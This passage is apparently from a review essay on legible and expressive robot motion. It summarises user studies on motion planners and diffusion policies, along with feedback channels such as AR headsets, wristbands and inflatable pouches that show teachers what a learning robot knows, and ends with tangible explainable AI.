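The planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly bends it in whichever direction raises the score. Nobody programmed it to exaggerate the way animators do, but it does, and more so when the goals are closer together. With three goals in a row, it goes straight to the middle one because bending either way would suggest a neighbour. It will also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect if that helps show the goal, so a robot working near people would need a separate rule about how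 much room to leave.

### Testing it on people

For the 2013 study, researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a character reaching for one of two objects. The character was a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a person whose head was cropped out so that their gaze wouldn't reveal the target. For each character, the researchers made one path with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score.

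Participants who knew the goal imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored more for guessing correctly earlier and got zero if they were wrong.

Legible paths scored an average of 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. Predictable paths matched expectations better by an average of 0.8 points. Both differences fit the theory but were small, since the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each measure. The legible path also helped less when the character was human. People guessed accurately but took longer, perhaps because they have firm ideas about how a human arm moves and lose confidence when it moves oddly.

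With HERB, the supposedly predictable path matched expectations no better than the legible one. The researchers then asked five people without technical backgrounds how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come round from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. A designer cannot match all these expectations with one path. But people still recognised HERB's goal sooner from the legible path, which suggests that the model of what people expect can be somewhat wrong and still be useful.

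Dragan and Srinivasa tested the limit on exaggeration with the moving dot. They made seven paths, from the direct one to one with a limit of 320, and 297 people each watched one. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected it to fall. At the highest limit, most people either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the score did not reflect what happened in between.

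They therefore showed the first half of a path to 90 more people and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence. People were more confident with the limit at 40 than with either the direct path or the limit at 320. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. Some exaggeration helps, but finding the right amount requires testing with people, because more exaggeration always raises the legibility score.

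*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 18 people prepared tea orders with a real robot, a task very different from watching a dot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and fetch ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each person worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which came from an ordinary planner that only reaches the goal without hitting anything. The researchers chose the least legible of several functional paths, so the results show how badly ordinary planning can turn out rather than how it usually does.

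When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. But the time for the whole order did not differ significantly. Some people identified the cup earlier but looked back at the robot to check, which took some of the time they had saved. When the cups were far apart, legible motion gave no advantage. Twelve people preferred it overall, but they felt no safer with it.

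The participants' ratings did not reliably reflect what they had expected. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some called it direct or efficient, although it took a longer path. The researchers then asked 16 other people, who had no task to do, to imagine the robot's path before watching videos of both motions. They chose the predictable motion as the closer match about 70% of the time. Apparently, people who have just worked easily with a robot decide afterwards that it moved as they had expected. This is a good reason to distrust studies that measure predictability only with a questionnaire at the end.

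Participants saw purposes in the functional motion too. Some thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and one said it had "tricked" them. People had similarly seen helpful intentions in a toolbar that changed at random.

### What the observer can see

The original method assumes that the observer sees the robot's exact position in three dimensions, but someone sitting beside the robot may hardly notice a swing to the right that is obvious from the front. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa project the path and the goals onto the observer's two-dimensional view and calculate legibility there. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher, so a robot reaching for it exaggerates its upward motion.

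In videos of a simulated robot arm, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the arm's path took their viewpoint into account, compared with 20% when it did not. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, even 44% is below the 50% expected from random guessing. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that from some angles no arm movement may be enough to show the goal, and suggest that the robot also use its head and torso.

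When something blocks the observer's view, their planner stops exaggerating the robot's movement behind the obstruction and makes the detour where the observer can see it. In one test, the robot passed behind a cover with a small window, and people found its goal clearer when the path went past the window. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni apply the same idea to robot waiters by planning routes that put the informative movements in a particular customer's field of view.

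This fix creates a new problem, because a path that makes the robot's goal clearer to someone in one chair can make it less clear to someone in another. A robot in a family kitchen would have to choose which person to make its goal clear to, and should probably favour the one whose hands are nearest its arm.

### When a straight reach is clearer

Some experiments have found that exaggeration doesn't help. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had people watch a Baxter robot's arm follow several kinds of path and predict its target. Rutgers University, where they did the work, reports that the clearest motions moved the hand in a straight line and pointed it at the target. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several designs and found that none was best overall,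 and that how human the robot looked affected which kind of motion was clear.

In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) began by asking 14 people to pick up one of two bottles, both normally and in a way that would show an observer which bottle they wanted. Half started with the normal version. When people tried to communicate, their movements took an average of 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and they opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the farther bottle from above. They rarely exaggerated the path of the reach. In a pilot, the people who exaggerated it a lot were those who already knew the research.

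The researchers then built these cues into 96 videos of a simulated arm and asked 30 people to guess the target as early as they could. A correct guess scored the share of the video watched so far, and a wrong guess scored 1, so lower scores are better. Movement without cues scored 0.53. Exaggeration alone was worse, at 0.63, but exaggeration with a change of grip scored 0.49. All four cues together did best, at 0.44. Part of the benefit from slowing down may come from the scoring, since someone who guesses after the same number of seconds has watched a smaller share of a longer video.

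Kebüde and colleagues partly defend exaggeration, noting that their videos had a single camera angle with poor depth and that the arm only swung sideways, away from the other object. Nikolaidis and colleagues set out to fix this problem. But the grip result is harder to explain by these limits, and it agrees with the Baxter finding. A hand that points at a bottle or shapes itself to grasp it gives information that a cost function based only on the hand's path leaves out. A designer would do well to try the wrist and fingers first and add a detour only if people still can't tell the robot's goal.

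### Goals and expectations the robot has to know

The probability formula needs a list of possible goals. That list is easy to write for a laboratory table with two bottles, but a kitchen worktop may hold thirty objects, and the robot's goal might be to wipe the surface between them. *Through the Clutter* notes that earlier methods had been tried only in uncluttered scenes. Its planner made a Baxter robot's motion significantly more legible to people watching in person during a crowded tool-sorting task, so the approach can work in clutter. Still, a planner can distinguish one tool from its neighbours only if it has a list of the things people regard as possible targets.

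The destination may also be the wrong thing to communicate. Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor cares more about which side it will pass on than which office it is going to. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) compares movement that shows the destination with movement that shows the passing side, including versions that adjust to how the walker reacts. In a kitchen, it might likewise be more useful to show whether the arm is about to cross in front of someone.

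The method also needs the right cost function, and the five answers about HERB show how much people can differ. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, describes two ways to handle this. The robot can learn what an observer expects from movements the observer demonstrates, or the observer can get used to the robot by watching it. Learning a full cost function from demonstrations is impractical for an arm with many joints, so Dragan adapts individual demonstrations to new situations instead. Familiarity also has limits, since in early tests it helped much less with stranger kinds of motion than with fairly natural ones.

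### When the policy keeps changing

Legible motion suits a changing policy because the robot shows its goal each time it moves. An observer who has missed every update can still see which cupboard it is reaching for. If the arm that learned from a push to prefer a longer, lower route for the coffee showed that choice at the start of the movement, its owner could push it back before it had gone far. But she would not learn that her earlier push had caused the change, or which other routes it had affected.

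Her old expectations can also mislead her. Suppose she has watched the robot go to goal B on four mornings out of five, and an update now sends it to A. Her starting probability for A is 0.2 instead of 0.5. In the worked example, she would give A a probability of only 0.28 halfway along the direct path. Even after the modest detour she would give it 0.44, so she would still think B more likely. A robot whose habits have just changed may therefore need to exaggerate its movements more than usual, just when odd movements are most likely to look like a fault. To judge how much to exaggerate, it would need to estimate what its owner still believes.

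An update can change how the robot moves as well as which goal it chooses. A robot that used to reach in a straight line might now reach in an arc. Makers could help by testing updates for changes in ordinary paths as well as for failures, and by keeping the style of movement fixed where they can.

The hardest problem is that a learned policy may have no explicit goal to show. The planners described so far choose a target first and then a path. A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, and nobody can easily tell which objects were possible targets.

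Recent work has started with simpler learned policies that receive the goal as coordinates. Many of these are diffusion models, which begin with random numbers and refine them step by step into a path like those in their training data. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained one on curved paths that they had ranked by legibility. A user can choose a value from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (legible). At the legible end, the model matched an earlier system built only to produce legible motion, and it always reached the target. The ambiguous end would suit a robot meant to hide its goal.

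*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original policy frozen and attaches small networks that change only its style. One network was trained on the most legible fifth of 200 demonstrations and another on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the software draws an ellipse that covers most of the space between the robot and its target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves in the legible style. Otherwise, it moves in the efficient one.

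They scored each path on both its efficiency and its distance from the wrong object, giving distance more weight when the objects were close together. The results in a block-reaching task were as follows.

| Policy | Objects easy to confuse | Objects easy to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Always-legible policy | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Policy that switches style | 0.58 | 0.74 |

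The switching policy was slightly less clear in confusing scenes but did much better in simple ones, and it still reached its target more than 98% of the time. It also ran on a physical arm, though it needed about five seconds to plan a movement, roughly the same as the original policy. This design is attractive for a system that changes, because engineers can adjust how the robot moves without changing what it has learned to do. But the style networks learned to correct one particular frozen policy, so updating that policy would probably require retraining them.

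Neither project has tested its paths on human observers. Both score a path higher for keeping away from the wrong object, which is roughly the kind of exaggeration that made people's guesses worse in Kebüde and colleagues' videos. The scores show that engineers can control the shape of a learned movement, but the benefit to observers is still a reasonable guess.

A robot can also use movement to show a goal it is still inferring. In shared autonomy, a person steers an arm while software infers what she wants and helps her reach it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) has the arm move in a way that reveals its current guess, so that she can correct it. A study with 15 people used a physical arm and two objects placed close together. In simulation, the researchers had paused midway to ask questions. Stopping the real arm would have interrupted the task and created a safety risk, so participants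 instead rated how intuitive the robot was and how well they had worked with it. The tea experiment is a reason to be cautious about treating such ratings as evidence that people read the robot's guess correctly.

### Showing a state instead of a goal

Expressive motion is a broader idea, in which the way a robot moves conveys something about its condition. Knight and Simmons (2016), in *Laban head-motions convey robot state*, borrowed a system from dance and acting training that describes movement by its time, space, weight and flow. They programmed contrasting versions of each quality into two small robots, one with two movable joints in its head and the other with four joints in total. People watching 72 videos online could recognise all four qualities. So even a very simple robot can move in recognisably different ways, and a learning robot might reach slowly and tentatively for an object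 it is uncertain about. This would be useful only if the hesitation matched the policy's actual uncertainty.

Designers also have to weigh body language against plainer ways of telling people things. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, asked 210 people to predict a four-legged robot's next action from videos in which it used expressive movement, lights, text or sound. Some videos combined signals, which either agreed or conflicted. Designers have to consider possible conflicts whenever they add a light to a robot whose movement already suggests something.

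*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) would still make movement the main way to show a robot's goal. It recommends smooth, repeatable motion in normal operation and more predictable behaviour as uncertainty grows. This is hard to reconcile with a planner that exaggerates more in ambiguous scenes, unless designers distinguish the observer's uncertainty from the robot's. A clearer but slightly odd path can help when the robot knows its goal and the observer doesn't. If the robot itself is unsure, exaggerating towards its best guess would make it look more certain than it is. Where movement cannot resolve the uncertainty, the paper recommends that the robot give way or ask.

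## The case for lights, projections and touch signals that report what was learned

A robot's movement can show its teacher where it is going, but not what her last correction taught it or how close it came to choosing another goal. In their review, Habibian and colleagues argue that a robot should report this kind of information to her as she teaches, using explicit signals where its movement isn't enough.

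A robot and the person teaching it can work in a loop. The robot first learns from something she does. Its software then reduces what it learned to something she can understand, because thousands of network parameters would mean nothing to her. A light, headset, wristband or other channel conveys this to her. Researchers then measure how she responds, since she may notice a signal and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the signal works, she teaches the robot better next time. For example, without a signal, someone teaching a car to drive on a motorway might demonstrate overtaking, lane changes and merging more or less at random. If she knows that the car is least certain about merging, she can concentrate on that.

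According to the review, researchers have mostly worked on one half of this loop at a time. Those who explain learned models usually show the explanation only on a computer screen, and specialists in displays and wearable devices rarely design them with learning in mind.

### Questions that show what the robot knows

A teacher can find out some of what a robot has learned without any added device, by watching it practise, make mistakes and ask for help. Once she has shown it what to do in some situation, she also tends to assume it won't repeat the mistake. Some learning methods make her more likely to be right by applying each correction to similar situations too. But a robot that learns efficiently needs fewer lessons, so she has fewer chances to see what it has learned.

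*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) studies robots that learn by showing a person two movements and asking which she prefers. Suppose the robot has learned from earlier answers to stack the plates, but not how high to carry them. Standard methods choose the question whose answer will give the robot the most information. That could be a choice between a low path that stacks the plates and a high path that leaves them scattered. Her answer helps to settle the height, but the question will probably make her think the robot hasn't learned to stack them either.

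To avoid this, the researchers model what a person reads into a question. They summarise the robot's learning as a list, z, which holds the average of each feature in the movements it would now make and the spread around that average. A feature with no spread is one the robot is sure about. They make the same list for the movements in a question and assume people expect the two to match:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−squared distance between the question's list and z)

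In their example, the robot is sure that the plates should end up stacked (distance from the stack 0, spread 0) but unsure about height (average 0.5, spread 0.3). Two possible questions compare as follows, with numbers chosen here for illustration.

| Movements in the question | Distance from stack (average, spread) | Height (average, spread) | Squared distance from z | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
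| Low and stacked, or high and scattered | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Low and stacked, or high and stacked | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

Both questions ask about height, but only the second gives a true picture of what the robot already knows. The robot chooses the question with the highest value of

information it expects to gain + λ × probability the person will give to the true z

When λ is 0, the robot considers only its own learning. The researchers suggest starting at 1. As the robot learns, the first term shrinks towards zero, so later questions serve mainly to inform the person. A robot with nothing left to learn would keep asking questions to show how much it knew, which might annoy its owner.

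In an online survey, 50 people watched sets of three questions from a robot arm and rated from 1 to 5 how well it understood each of three preferences. They correctly rated it as less sure about the preferences it was still learning. A second survey of 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied two uncertain preferences at once and questions that varied one at a time. With more than three preferences, however, people might lose track.

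Both surveys used only questions designed to be revealing. In simulations, questions chosen only to benefit the robot revealed no more to people about its learning than random questions did, while the combined method both benefited the robot and revealed its learning. But the simulated people interpreted questions with the same formula the robot used, so the surveys are better evidence about real teachers.

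### Doubt, critical states and chosen examples

A robot that learns by copying demonstrations often has no short list of features to summarise. Its software can instead estimate uncertainty by training several policies on the same demonstrations, from different random starting values, and comparing their outputs. Five policies might place a chair leg at 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 centimetres along a table, a standard deviation of about 0.6 centimetres. For the next leg, the positions might be 12, 14, 28, 30 and 31 centimetres, a standard deviation of about 8 centimetres. If the designer sets the threshold at 2 centimetres, the robot reports that it is confident about the first leg and unsure about the second.

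This loses some information. The average for the second leg is 23 centimetres, where none of the five policies would have put it. A teacher who saw a warning at that spot would know the robot was unsure, but not that its policies had split between two places. The policies can also agree on a mistake, especially if they all learned it from the same bad lesson.

A robot cannot show its teacher every decision it would make, so designers have to choose which ones to show. Habibian and colleagues describe methods that pick out critical states, the moments when departing from the learned policy would hurt performance most, by the robot's own estimate. For the chair-building arm, that might be the moment it lowers a leg into its socket. Showing only critical states gives the teacher less to inspect, but people find it hard to imagine a whole movement from isolated moments. Some systems therefore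 show longer stretches that include several critical states.

In machine teaching, the robot chooses demonstrations that reveal the goal it has learned. A self-driving car might play a video of itself merging just in front of another car to show that it has learned an aggressive style. Some viewers may understand this, but others may conclude that the car has learned to favor lane changes. Starting with simple examples and gradually making them more complex can help.

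Software can also put a policy into words or fit a simpler model to it. One system answers questions by filling in sentence templates. A person can ask when the robot inspects a part, for example, and hear that it does so when the part is the wrong size or shape. Another converts a neural network into a decision tree, which is easier to read but may leave out some of what the network does. A third builds the policy from a few familiar manoeuvres, such as turning right or going straight. The review reports that people who watched short videos of these manoeuvres guessed the robot's next action more accurately.

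### What a resisting arm tells the hand

A person who guides a robot arm by hand can feel how hard it pushes back. If it keeps resisting as she moves it towards the table, she may reasonably conclude that it has not learned the task. If the arm learns from her push, its planned path moves and she feels the force change. When she lets go, she sees the arm continue along the new path. This works only if the arm learns immediately instead of storing her corrections for later.

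People can feel resistance without extra equipment and without looking away from their work. But it is ambiguous, because a stiff joint or a heavy load can feel much like resistance from an unchanged plan.

Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, use force more deliberately. An operator holds one robot arm to steer another, which hangs from a flying platform and can pick up an inspection robot or close an industrial valve. A neural network estimates where the target is, and the software adds a force that guides the arm towards it:

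total force = α × operator's force + (1 − α) × guiding force

When the network's uncertainty is low, α is ½. When uncertainty rises above a threshold, α becomes 1 and the guidance disappears, which the operator can feel in her hand. A headset also shows the uncertainty and how control is divided, and a pedal lets her change the division herself. In tests, including a 15-person study, the system improved performance and kept working when the network failed. The system signals only uncertainty about what the robot sees, not about what it should do. But an arm learning to put away dishes could withdraw its help in the same way when it reached a shelf it hadn't been taught about.

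### What each channel can carry

Most signals need a dedicated channel. The main choices include augmented reality, which overlays computer images on the real scene, and haptic feedback, which conveys information through touch. These channels differ in how much information they can carry and how much of the person's attention they take.

| Channel | Carries well | Attention it takes | Main drawback |
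|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on the robot | Status, such as "moving" or "needs help" | A glance, so one person can watch several robots | Very little detail |
| Projection onto nearby surfaces | Directions, objects, areas the robot will use | A look at the workspace | Simple images only |
| Augmented reality headset | Paths and positions in three dimensions | The person must face the robot | Weight and discomfort |
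| Computer screen | Text, video and numbers | The person must look away from the robot | A flat picture can hide errors in depth |
| Speech | Reasons and answers to questions | Listening, from any position | Long explanations overload people, and tone can mislead |
| Beeps and tones | Alerts, or one quantity that rises and falls | Very little | People have to learn or guess the meaning |
| Wristband | Alerts and simple directions | None until it goes off | Few distinct messages |
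| Inflatable display on the arm | How unsure the robot is | Little, if her hand is already there | Works only while she touches it |

The review recommends matching the channel to the information. A planned path is continuous and has a shape, so it suits a visual display, while an occasional warning suits touch or sound. More detail doesn't always help. People found errors in a robot's policy more accurately after short, focused spoken explanations than after long ones. In another comparison, people were no better at recognising faulty movements in augmented reality than on an ordinary screen, although they found augmented reality more natural.

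In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and sorted the 172 separate signals they found into four types.

| Type | Purpose | Example | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Announce a coming movement | A headset shows the arm's path | 93 |
| State | Report the robot's condition or what it has detected | A light strip shows whether it is active | 39 |
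| Instruction | Ask a person to do something | A robot asks someone to open a door | 27 |
| Attention | Make a person look before another signal | A robot gently bumps into a deaf owner | 13 |

The signals also differ in where they appear. The robot itself carries 114 of them, 50 come from devices that people wear or hold, and only 8 come from the surroundings. Of the same signals, 105 are tied to a place, like a highlighted object, and 67 need translating, like a flashing light. About as many signals are continuous as intermittent.

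Pascher and colleagues advise designers to decide first who the signal is for. A collaborator shares the robot's task, an observer supervises it, a coworker does a separate job beside it, and a bystander happens to be there. More than half the signals were for observers. A teacher is partly an observer and partly a collaborator, and she needs to know more than either. None of the four types of signal is specifically about learning, so a report of what the robot has learned would have to go under "state", which accounts for less than a quarter of the signals. Designers have evidently put much more work into announcing the robot's next movement than into reporting what it has learned.

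The reviewed studies generally support placing signals close to the task. In one assembly task, people noticed a light bracelet on the robot more readily than lights further away when the bracelet was near the workspace. Combining different kinds of signal often helped too. But nearly all the research paired one person with one robot, so it is a poor guide to how well these signals would work in a busy kitchen.

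### Paths in a headset and alerts on the wrist

Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, wanted to show a robot's remaining alternatives as well as its current choice. Participants steered a robot arm with a joystick while software inferred their goal from a fixed list and helped move the arm. A headset displayed a path to every possible goal. As each joystick movement changed the probabilities, unlikely paths became transparent and likely ones turned from dull grey to bright orange.

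Someone looking the other way would miss all this, so the researchers built a wristband that squeezes and vibrates. It goes off when the robot needs to know the goal before it can choose a good move. The software calculates

criticality = sum over goals of P(goal) × (value of the best move towards that goal − value of the robot's planned move)

The value of a move is minus the squared distance that remains to the goal. Suppose one shelf is a unit above the robot's hand and another is a unit below, each is equally likely to be the goal, and the hand moves half a unit at a time. The robot's best compromise is to go straight ahead. When the shelves are 4 units ahead, this leaves a squared distance of 13.25 to either one, while moving directly toward the goal would leave 13.13, so the criticality is only 0.12. When they are 1 unit ahead, the distances are 1.25 and 0.84, and the criticality is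 0.41. With a threshold of 0.4, the wristband would signal her only late in the approach, just as the robot had to choose.

The software also chooses a vibration pattern to suggest which kind of correction would be most useful. Vibrations that alternate between the top and bottom of the wrist signal that the person should steer up or down.

Ten people tried four versions: the headset, the wristband, both together, and a computer screen that showed the probabilities and a written alert. They did four tasks with each, such as putting a cup on a shelf, while playing a tracking game on a screen that faced away from the robot. One task was designed so that, halfway through, the software discarded what it had learned and the person had to notice and teach it again. This was about as close as the experiment came to an update that spoils an earlier lesson.

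With the headset and wristband together, people spent less time steering than with any other version, and taught more efficiently. Efficiency meant the robot's final probability for the correct goal divided by the steering time, so the two results overlap. People scored better at the game whenever they had the wristband, and adding the headset made no significant difference. Overall, the headset alone was no better than the screen at reducing steering time, although the researchers had expected it to be. Several people also disliked wearing it. Mullen and colleagues therefore suggest that a well-placed screen with a wristband might work as well as the headset and wristband, which seems likely and would be much more convenient.

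### Inflatable pouches around the arm

When a person teaches a robot arm by hand, the best place for a signal is the arm itself, because they are already holding it. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) covered part of an arm with thin plastic pouches that inflate more as the robot becomes less certain, from 1 pound per square inch (psi) at full confidence to 3 psi at complete uncertainty.

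In a first test of what people could feel, ten people touched pairs of pressures on a stationary pipe and said which was higher. On average, they could reliably tell a pressure from 2 psi when it differed by about 0.23 psi, or about 11 percentage points of uncertainty on the robot's scale. The most sensitive person needed a difference of only 0.10 psi, and the least sensitive needed 0.44 psi. In a repeat of the test, people spent about 25 seconds on each pair, far longer than a teacher can spend feeling the arm at each point in a task. The teacher can probably count on recognising "sure", "unsure" and something in between.

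In the first teaching experiment, the researchers trained a robot arm on five expert demonstrations of each task, with either the beginning or the end removed. Ten people guided the arm through the whole task, tried to identify the missing part from the robot's signals, and then taught only that part. The signals came from the wrapped pouches, the same pouches lying on the table, or a screen showing uncertainty as a percentage.

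The wrapped pouches led to the shortest lessons and the largest fall in the robot's uncertainty. People also chose the missing part more accurately with them than with the pouches on the table, though not significantly more accurately than with the screen. Since all three versions gave the same information, putting it under the teacher's hand seems to have helped. The experiment measured how much more confident the robot became, but the paper does not report how well it then did the tasks.

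A single pressure can show that the robot needs help but not what kind. The researchers therefore tried three pressures in two layouts. One put a different signal on each of three parts of the arm, and the other put all three signals side by side at every part. In a test on stationary pipes, ten people picked out the odd pressure 96% of the time with the first layout, taking 15 seconds, and 93% of the time with the second, taking 12 seconds.

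The order reversed when people had to move a robot arm. Twelve people guided one through a mock welding task while signals indicated whether to attend to its distance from the table edge, its height or its angle. Their demonstrations improved more with the pouches side by side than spread out, because they had to keep moving their hands to check the spread-out ones. The side-by-side pouches and a screen produced similar improvements, but people finished faster with the pouches because they didn't have to keep stopping to look up. Eight people preferred the side-by-side pouches, four preferred the screen and nobody preferred the spread-out pouches. The researchers had decided in advance that the robot would prompt people about all three features, in random order, so the experiment shows that people can follow such prompts but not that a robot can generate the right ones.

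### Teaching an arm to build a chair

Habibian and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a case study in which twelve people taught a robot arm to fit legs to a chair. The arm had first been trained on a few expert examples, and people could stop it at any time and guide it to the right position. The software added each correction to its data and retrained a group of policies to reduce the squared difference between their actions and the teacher's. The average of the policies' actions set the arm's next position, and the software treated wide disagreement among them as uncertainty.

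Everyone taught the robot in three ways, in varying order, and its new learning was erased each time. In the first, their only feedback was the robot's movements. In the second, a screen showed a simulated arm with a sphere at each position the robot had learned, coloured green if the policies agreed and red if they didn't. In the third, a headset showed the positions in the real workspace, and a wristband squeezed when the robot approached one where it was uncertain.

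With movement alone, people misread which leg the robot was trying to fit 35% of the time. In one case, the arm was reaching for the leg on the far left and the teacher redirected it towards the one on the far right. With either display, people corrected the step the robot was attempting in every trial. The arm also ended up placing the parts more accurately with the screen than with movement alone, and most accurately with the headset and wristband.

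This is good evidence that a bad lesson can begin with a misunderstanding about what the robot is doing, but weaker evidence that people understood what it had learned. The displays marked the robot's next target, so people didn't have to predict it, and nobody was asked what the arm would do with a chair in a new position. The study also compared the displays with ordinary movement, and a legible reach might have prevented some of the confusion about the legs without any display. People used the headset and wristband together, so it's unclear which of them helped.

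The version people liked best did not produce the most accurate robot. People found both the screen and the headset easier to interpret than movement alone, and preferred them, but only the screen significantly increased their trust and their sense that the robot was learning. Several preferred the screen to the headset, which was heavy and uncomfortable, although others complained that the screen made them look away from the robot.

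### Newer studies of feedback during teaching

More recent work suggests that this mismatch between preference and results is not limited to one headset. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) gave people feedback on whether a robot could physically perform the movement they were demonstrating. They taught it to insert a peg and trace a circle, with feedback through sight, touch or both. People tended to prefer touch to sight, but the robot succeeded most often when it had learned from demonstrations given with both. In one task, touch alone produced the most feasible demonstrations but a less successful policy than sight alone, so a movement the robot can perform is evidently not always a good one for it to learn from.

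*RUMI* (2026) used augmented reality to show five inexperienced people a virtual robot following their demonstrations. The participants moved more slowly, apparently to let it catch up. This probably makes their recordings easier for a real robot to copy, though a study of five people is only a first indication. Like the feasibility signals, the virtual robot shows a teacher the robot's physical limits rather than what it has learned.

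A display can also become less useful over time. In *Assisting MoCap-Based Teleoperation of Robot Arm using Augmented Reality Visualisations*, a 2025 experiment in which people steered a robot with their own arm movements, a virtual arm made no significant difference to how quickly they matched a series of poses. Thirteen participants found it helpful, but six said it had helped them learn the controls only at the beginning. A household robot could reasonably show a lot in its first week, much less later, and more again after an update.

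Another approach is to show people the training examples before the robot learns from them. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes ARCADE, a system that generates variations on a single demonstration and lets the user review them in augmented reality before training. Discarding a bad example at that stage is easier than working out later which one changed the robot's behaviour.

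### More information, more work

Supporters of these signals acknowledge their limits. Habibian and colleagues cite evidence that denser feedback can improve people's awareness of a situation but takes more mental effort to process. A detailed signal gives a fuller account of the policy than a simple one, but it takes longer to read, and a teacher guiding a heavy arm may have no attention left for it. Splitting the information between sight and touch can reduce the load, though badly matched signals can confuse people and even lower their trust.

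Researchers also have trouble finding out whether a signal worked. They can calculate how far the robot's parameters are from the ideal ones, but a small error there can still produce bad behaviour. A better measure is regret, the reward for the best possible movement minus the reward for the one the robot has learned. Researchers have no equally direct measure of the teacher's mental model. Most studies give her a questionnaire afterwards, with statements such as "I could tell what the robot had learned", but her agreement shows only that she felt informed. Brain activity and eye movements might one day give a continuous measure, but nobody has established how closely they follow what a person understands about a learning robot.

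People also respond to signals differently. A squeeze that one teacher notices at once may be too faint for another, and two viewers can draw different lessons from the same video of a car. Some researchers therefore have the robot learn how each person responds and adjust its signals to match. This may well help, but because the signals then change too, the owner has another learning system to anticipate.

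## The case for giving AI a physical form that people can handle

With the signals described so far, a designer decides what the robot should report, and software sends that message through a light, headset or wristband. Other designers would rather give people an object that represents the AI or is connected to it. People would then learn how the AI behaves by turning, squeezing or moving the object, much as they learn to steer a bicycle by riding it.

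### Two meanings of "grasp"

*From "Explainable AI" to "Graspable AI"* (Ghajargar, Bardzell and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for a design workshop, suggests that physical objects could help people understand AI by drawing on skills they already use in everyday life. The proposal was a response to explainable AI, the research field that tries to show people, mostly with text and charts, how and why a system reached its results. The researchers chose the word "graspable" because people grasp both objects and ideas.

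Two of the proposal's three parts are "graspable forms" and "graspable behaviours". Graspable forms are physical shapes that work as a whole and convey what a system is doing, such as classifying, learning or explaining. Graspable behaviours concern change over time. Ghajargar and colleagues ask how a system's physical form should change as it learns, and they mention growth as a familiar metaphor but leave the question open. The question is hard because an object that keeps its shape may misrepresent the model after an update, but changing the shape may remove the familiarity that made the object useful.

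The third part, "interaction criticism", judges an object by its form, its maker's intentions, the user's experience and the society around them. Ghajargar and colleagues hope that physical objects will let more people question AI systems. They also ask whether a designer should make an object hard to hold because the model is hard to understand. The idea is sensible, since a smooth, pleasant object could make an unpredictable model seem simple.

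A year later, Ghajargar, Bardzell and colleagues (2022), in *Graspable AI*, proposed using physical form, alongside speech and images, to explain AI. They acknowledged that researchers did not yet understand well how handling an object could support an explanation.

### Choosing an object for an explanation

*Tangible Explainable AI* (Colley, Väänänen and Häkkilä, 2022) offers designers a framework that matches four common kinds of AI explanation with things people can handle. Its example is a model that predicts whether someone has diabetes from factors such as age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height.

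| Explanation | What it tells the person | Possible object |
|---|---|---|
| Feature relevance | How much each factor influenced the prediction | A bar chart with solid bars that rise and fall |
| Local explanation | What would have changed this prediction | A table on which she moves objects to alter the factors |
| Simplified rules | A short set of rules that approximates the model | Electronic playing cards that lead her through a decision tree |
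| Visual explanation | How the prediction varies with one factor | A sandbox with colours projected according to the sand's height |

In another design, a person sets each factor with a slider, and the sliders for more important factors are harder to move. The usual measure of importance is the Shapley value, which averages what a factor adds to the prediction over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose the model gives a younger person with a normal BMI a 10% risk. A high BMI adds 10 percentage points, being over 60 adds 5, and having both adds another 15, so the model gives an older person with a high BMI a 40% risk.

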